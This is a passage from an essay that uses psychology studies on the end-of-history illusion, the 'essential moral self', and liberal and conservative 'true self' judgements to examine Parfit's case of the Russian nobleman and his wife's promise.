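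Berreby reports another objection, from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. It concerns a study in which people predicted whether their best friend and their favourite food, music, hobby and type of holiday would be the same in ten years. Suppose each of the five has a 40 per cent chance of changing. The best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person predicts no changes, even though she expects two of the five to change on average and has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one change. People ten years older will remember two changes on average, so the two groups' answers will differ even though neither group has made a mistake.

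The values study has a similar weakness. Someone who thinks security is equally likely to become more or less important to her can reasonably predict today's rating, even if she is sure it will change. Because the researchers counted movement in either direction as change, she would seem to have expected none. They also asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the past ten years and how much they would change over the next ten, and the gap was still there. That is a good answer to the objection for change in general, but the question didn't mention values.

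A better test follows the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of the American survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10. In the second round, they also said how they expected to rate their lives in ten years. About 38 per cent accurately predicted how much their rating would change, 26 per cent expected too much change and 36 per cent expected too little. Harris and Busseri stress that most people were accurate or expected too much change, but among those who were wrong, more expected too little.

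Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, disputed the conclusion, and Busseri and Harris (2020) defended it. Neither side's data are much evidence about values, since a person can become happier without changing her mind about anything. The size of the illusion may also depend on culture. According to *The Psychologist*, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura analysed data on about 5,000 middle-aged people and found differences between Japanese and American participants.

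If the illusion does extend to values, the young Russian has partly escaped it, because he takes seriously the possibility that his socialism will fade. The landowner may be more prone to it, since when he asks for the estates back at fifty, he may assume, as his younger self refused to, that his current opinion is final.

In another experiment, Quoidbach and colleagues asked some people what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and others what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago next week. They concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. This doesn't count against the young Russian's plan, because a concert ticket is for the buyer's own enjoyment, whereas he wants the peasants to have the land even if the landowner he becomes hates the idea. These studies measured how much people expected to change,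 not whether they would change for the better, so he could be right that he will change and still be wrong that the change will corrupt him.

### Which changes seem to replace a person

Beck's point that the landowner keeps most of his psychological links to his youth matters less if some links count for more than others, and most people seem to think they do. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Participants rated whether the patient was still Jim, from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average was 2.3 if he thought and acted as before, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience. Only the last average was on the "not Jim" side of the scale.

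Another of their experiments is closer to the Russian nobleman's case. Seventy-nine people imagined meeting a friend they had known when he was 25 and hadn't seen for forty years. They rated how much each of 56 changes would alter his "true self", from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral changes averaged 62 per cent, personality changes 45, memory changes 36, and changes in preferences, such as a new taste for classical music, 31. Every moral change scored higher than every other kind of change.

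FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication of this work, by Feldman and Wong (2025), and records it as successful. There is also some evidence from families of people with dementia. A comment in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* mentions a study by Strohminger in which families reported a more acute loss of the patient's "true self" when the illness was frontotemporal dementia, which affects moral judgement, than when it was Alzheimer's disease.

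So the young man's claim that he won't survive the loss of his ideals is less eccentric than it sounds, at least as a description of how others might see him. But socialism may not be the kind of moral trait whose loss has this effect. Jim can no longer tell right from wrong or be moved by suffering, whereas the landowner may be as honest and kind as ever and merely disagree with his younger self about who should own land.

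In a poster on three studies, Matthew Taylor, Kalbach and Rose argue that judgements of identity depend directly on whether someone keeps his purpose, not on his moral character. One of their cases concerns Stanley, a hacker of bad character who is injured in an accident. If they are right, the wife might feel she has lost the young man because her husband no longer has the aim he lived for, whether or not he has become a worse man.

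### Tobia's test of Parfit's case

Strohminger and Nichols's participants imagined the friend getting better in some ways and worse in others. Moral improvements and declines both scored high, but the worst changes scored highest, with 74 for becoming racist and 71 for becoming cruel, compared with 61 for becoming honest or generous. These changes aren't equal in size, so we can't tell from the figures whether direction matters in itself.

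Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tried to keep the size of the change the same in both directions. Gage was a nineteenth-century railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain and left him notably crueller. Tobia gave each of 140 people one of two versions of the story, in which either a very kind man becomes very cruel or a very cruel man becomes very kind. They answered on a scale from 1 (he is still the same person) to 7 (the original man no longer exists). The average rating was 3.26 for the man who became cruel and 2.61 for the man who became kind, a fairly small difference of about 0.36 of a standard deviation.

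Tobia then gave another 140 people the Russian's story. The design was split evenly between Parfit's 1984 version and one with the politics reversed, in which a young man with "anti-socialist ideals" tries to keep the peasants from ever getting the land and later wants to give it to them. Participants rated which of two imaginary commentators they agreed with, on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Art) to 7 (full agreement with Bart). Art thinks the old Russian is the same person and can release his wife from her promise, while Bart thinks he is a different person and can't. The average was 3.63 for Parfit's version and 2.85 for the reversed one.

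People were therefore more inclined to say that the young man was gone when he changed from giving the land away to keeping it. But both averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even in Parfit's own version participants leaned towards thinking that the husband was the same man and that his wife was free, although philosophers often cite the case as one in which a big change seems to produce a new person.

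The printed statistics are also inconsistent. Tobia reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, but the standard deviations in the article imply about 0.33. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference of 0.33 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the standard deviations, 2.85, is the same as the other group's average, so it may be a misprint. The effect is modest by either figure and comes from one sample.

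The design also leaves other explanations open. A single question covered both identity and release, so participants couldn't answer that the husband was the same man but that his wife should still refuse him. Tobia calls the move towards giving the land away an improvement, but doesn't report asking participants whether they agreed. Only the man in Parfit's version profits from changing his mind, which may have made some participants distrust him whatever they thought about land reform.

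Tobia finds the same pattern in fiction. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation makes Charlie, a man with a mental disability, highly intelligent, but the effect later wears off. Readers tend to think that Charlie survives the operation, but to describe his decline as a kind of death. Yet the two changes are about equally large, and Charlie ends up very much as he was at the beginning.

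### Liberals, conservatives and the "true self"

If people's own values affect these judgements, people with different values should disagree about the same change. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this by asking people whether someone's change showed his true self emerging. Their two studies were small, with 130 and 201 people. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans after publishing their plan.

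The first study compared changes that nearly everyone would call good or bad, such as a neglectful parent becoming a caring one, or the reverse. On a nine-point scale, participants in the replication gave good changes an average of 6.81 for reflecting the person's true self and bad changes 5.23. The second study used changes that appeal to one political side. Four of them moved in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy. The other four moved in a liberal direction, for example from sexism to support for equality or from greed to generosity. Participants rated how far each change came from something that had always been deep within the person:

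| | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each side saw more of the true self in changes towards its own values. This pattern accounted for only about 4 per cent of the relevant variation in the ratings in the original study, but about 35 per cent in the replication. In the first study, Lee and Feldman also found a smaller effect than the original, though still a substantial one. The political result is more relevant to the Russian's case, and the evidence for it is now much better than it was in 2014.

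Conservatives still rated the liberal changes slightly above the middle of the scale, perhaps because many conservatives also admire generosity. People also often accept that a bad change reveals who someone really is. When Lee and Feldman made participants choose between the "true self", a "surface self" learned from others, and neither, participants chose the true self for just over half of the bad changes. A reader who dislikes the landowner might therefore say that he was always a landlord at heart and had picked up his socialism from his friends.

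That reader would think the landowner a bad man without thinking him corrupted, because she believes he was never good underneath. So a low rating for the true self isn't the same as a judgment of corruption, which none of these experiments measured directly. The tendency to see people as good deep down does seem to be widespread. According to Cognition and Culture, researchers have found it even among Russians, whom the page describes as notoriously misanthropic.

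### What this means for the wife's judgement

The experiments suggest that the wife's feeling that the young man has gone could depend partly on what she thinks of the change. If she had always doubted that the peasants should have the land, she might feel that the same husband, with the same memories and habits, had at last become himself. Her feeling may therefore support Parfit's argument that her promise could still bind her less than it seems to.

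Suppose two women, one a socialist and the other a conservative, made this promise to two very similar men, who later changed in the same way. If the women judge as the experiments' participants tended to, the socialist is more likely to feel that her husband has gone and that she is still bound by the promise, while the conservative is more likely to accept being released from it. But a woman's politics shouldn't affect how strongly her promise binds her.

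Parfit could tell both women to ignore the feeling and consider only how many psychological connections remain. This would treat them alike, but it would bring back Beck's objection and make it less intuitive to say that the young man no longer exists.

Tobia offers two ways of understanding the results. If the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, people's intuitions about these stories are poor evidence, because an irrelevant factor influences them. Perhaps people who say that a man is "no longer Gage" are exaggerating, like someone who says "I'm not myself today". *One—But Not the Same* examines whether "same person" in such remarks means being one and the same individual or only being alike.

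The other possibility is that getting worse can end a person in a way that getting better can't. Then the wife may be right that the young man has gone, but to establish that, she must first decide whether her husband has got worse. If he says he has grown wiser, she can't answer him merely by saying that the man she married no longer exists, because whether that is true would depend on whether he has got worse, which is what they disagree about.

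The values of the nobleman's wife are a problem only when she presents her judgement as a neutral report about identity. If she says instead that her husband has been corrupted, she is openly relying on her values. The political differences in Lee and Feldman's results don't show that the liberals or the conservatives were wrong. A question can still have a right answer when people's loyalties affect how they judge it, as when supporters of two football teams disagree about whether a tackle was a foul.

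The landowner's judgement is open to the same suspicion. Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 83 out of 100 for moral goodness and the average person's 72. If the landowner feels that he became his real self at about the time he inherited the estates, he may well be flattering himself, but his wife would need to know more about him to show that he is wrong about the land.
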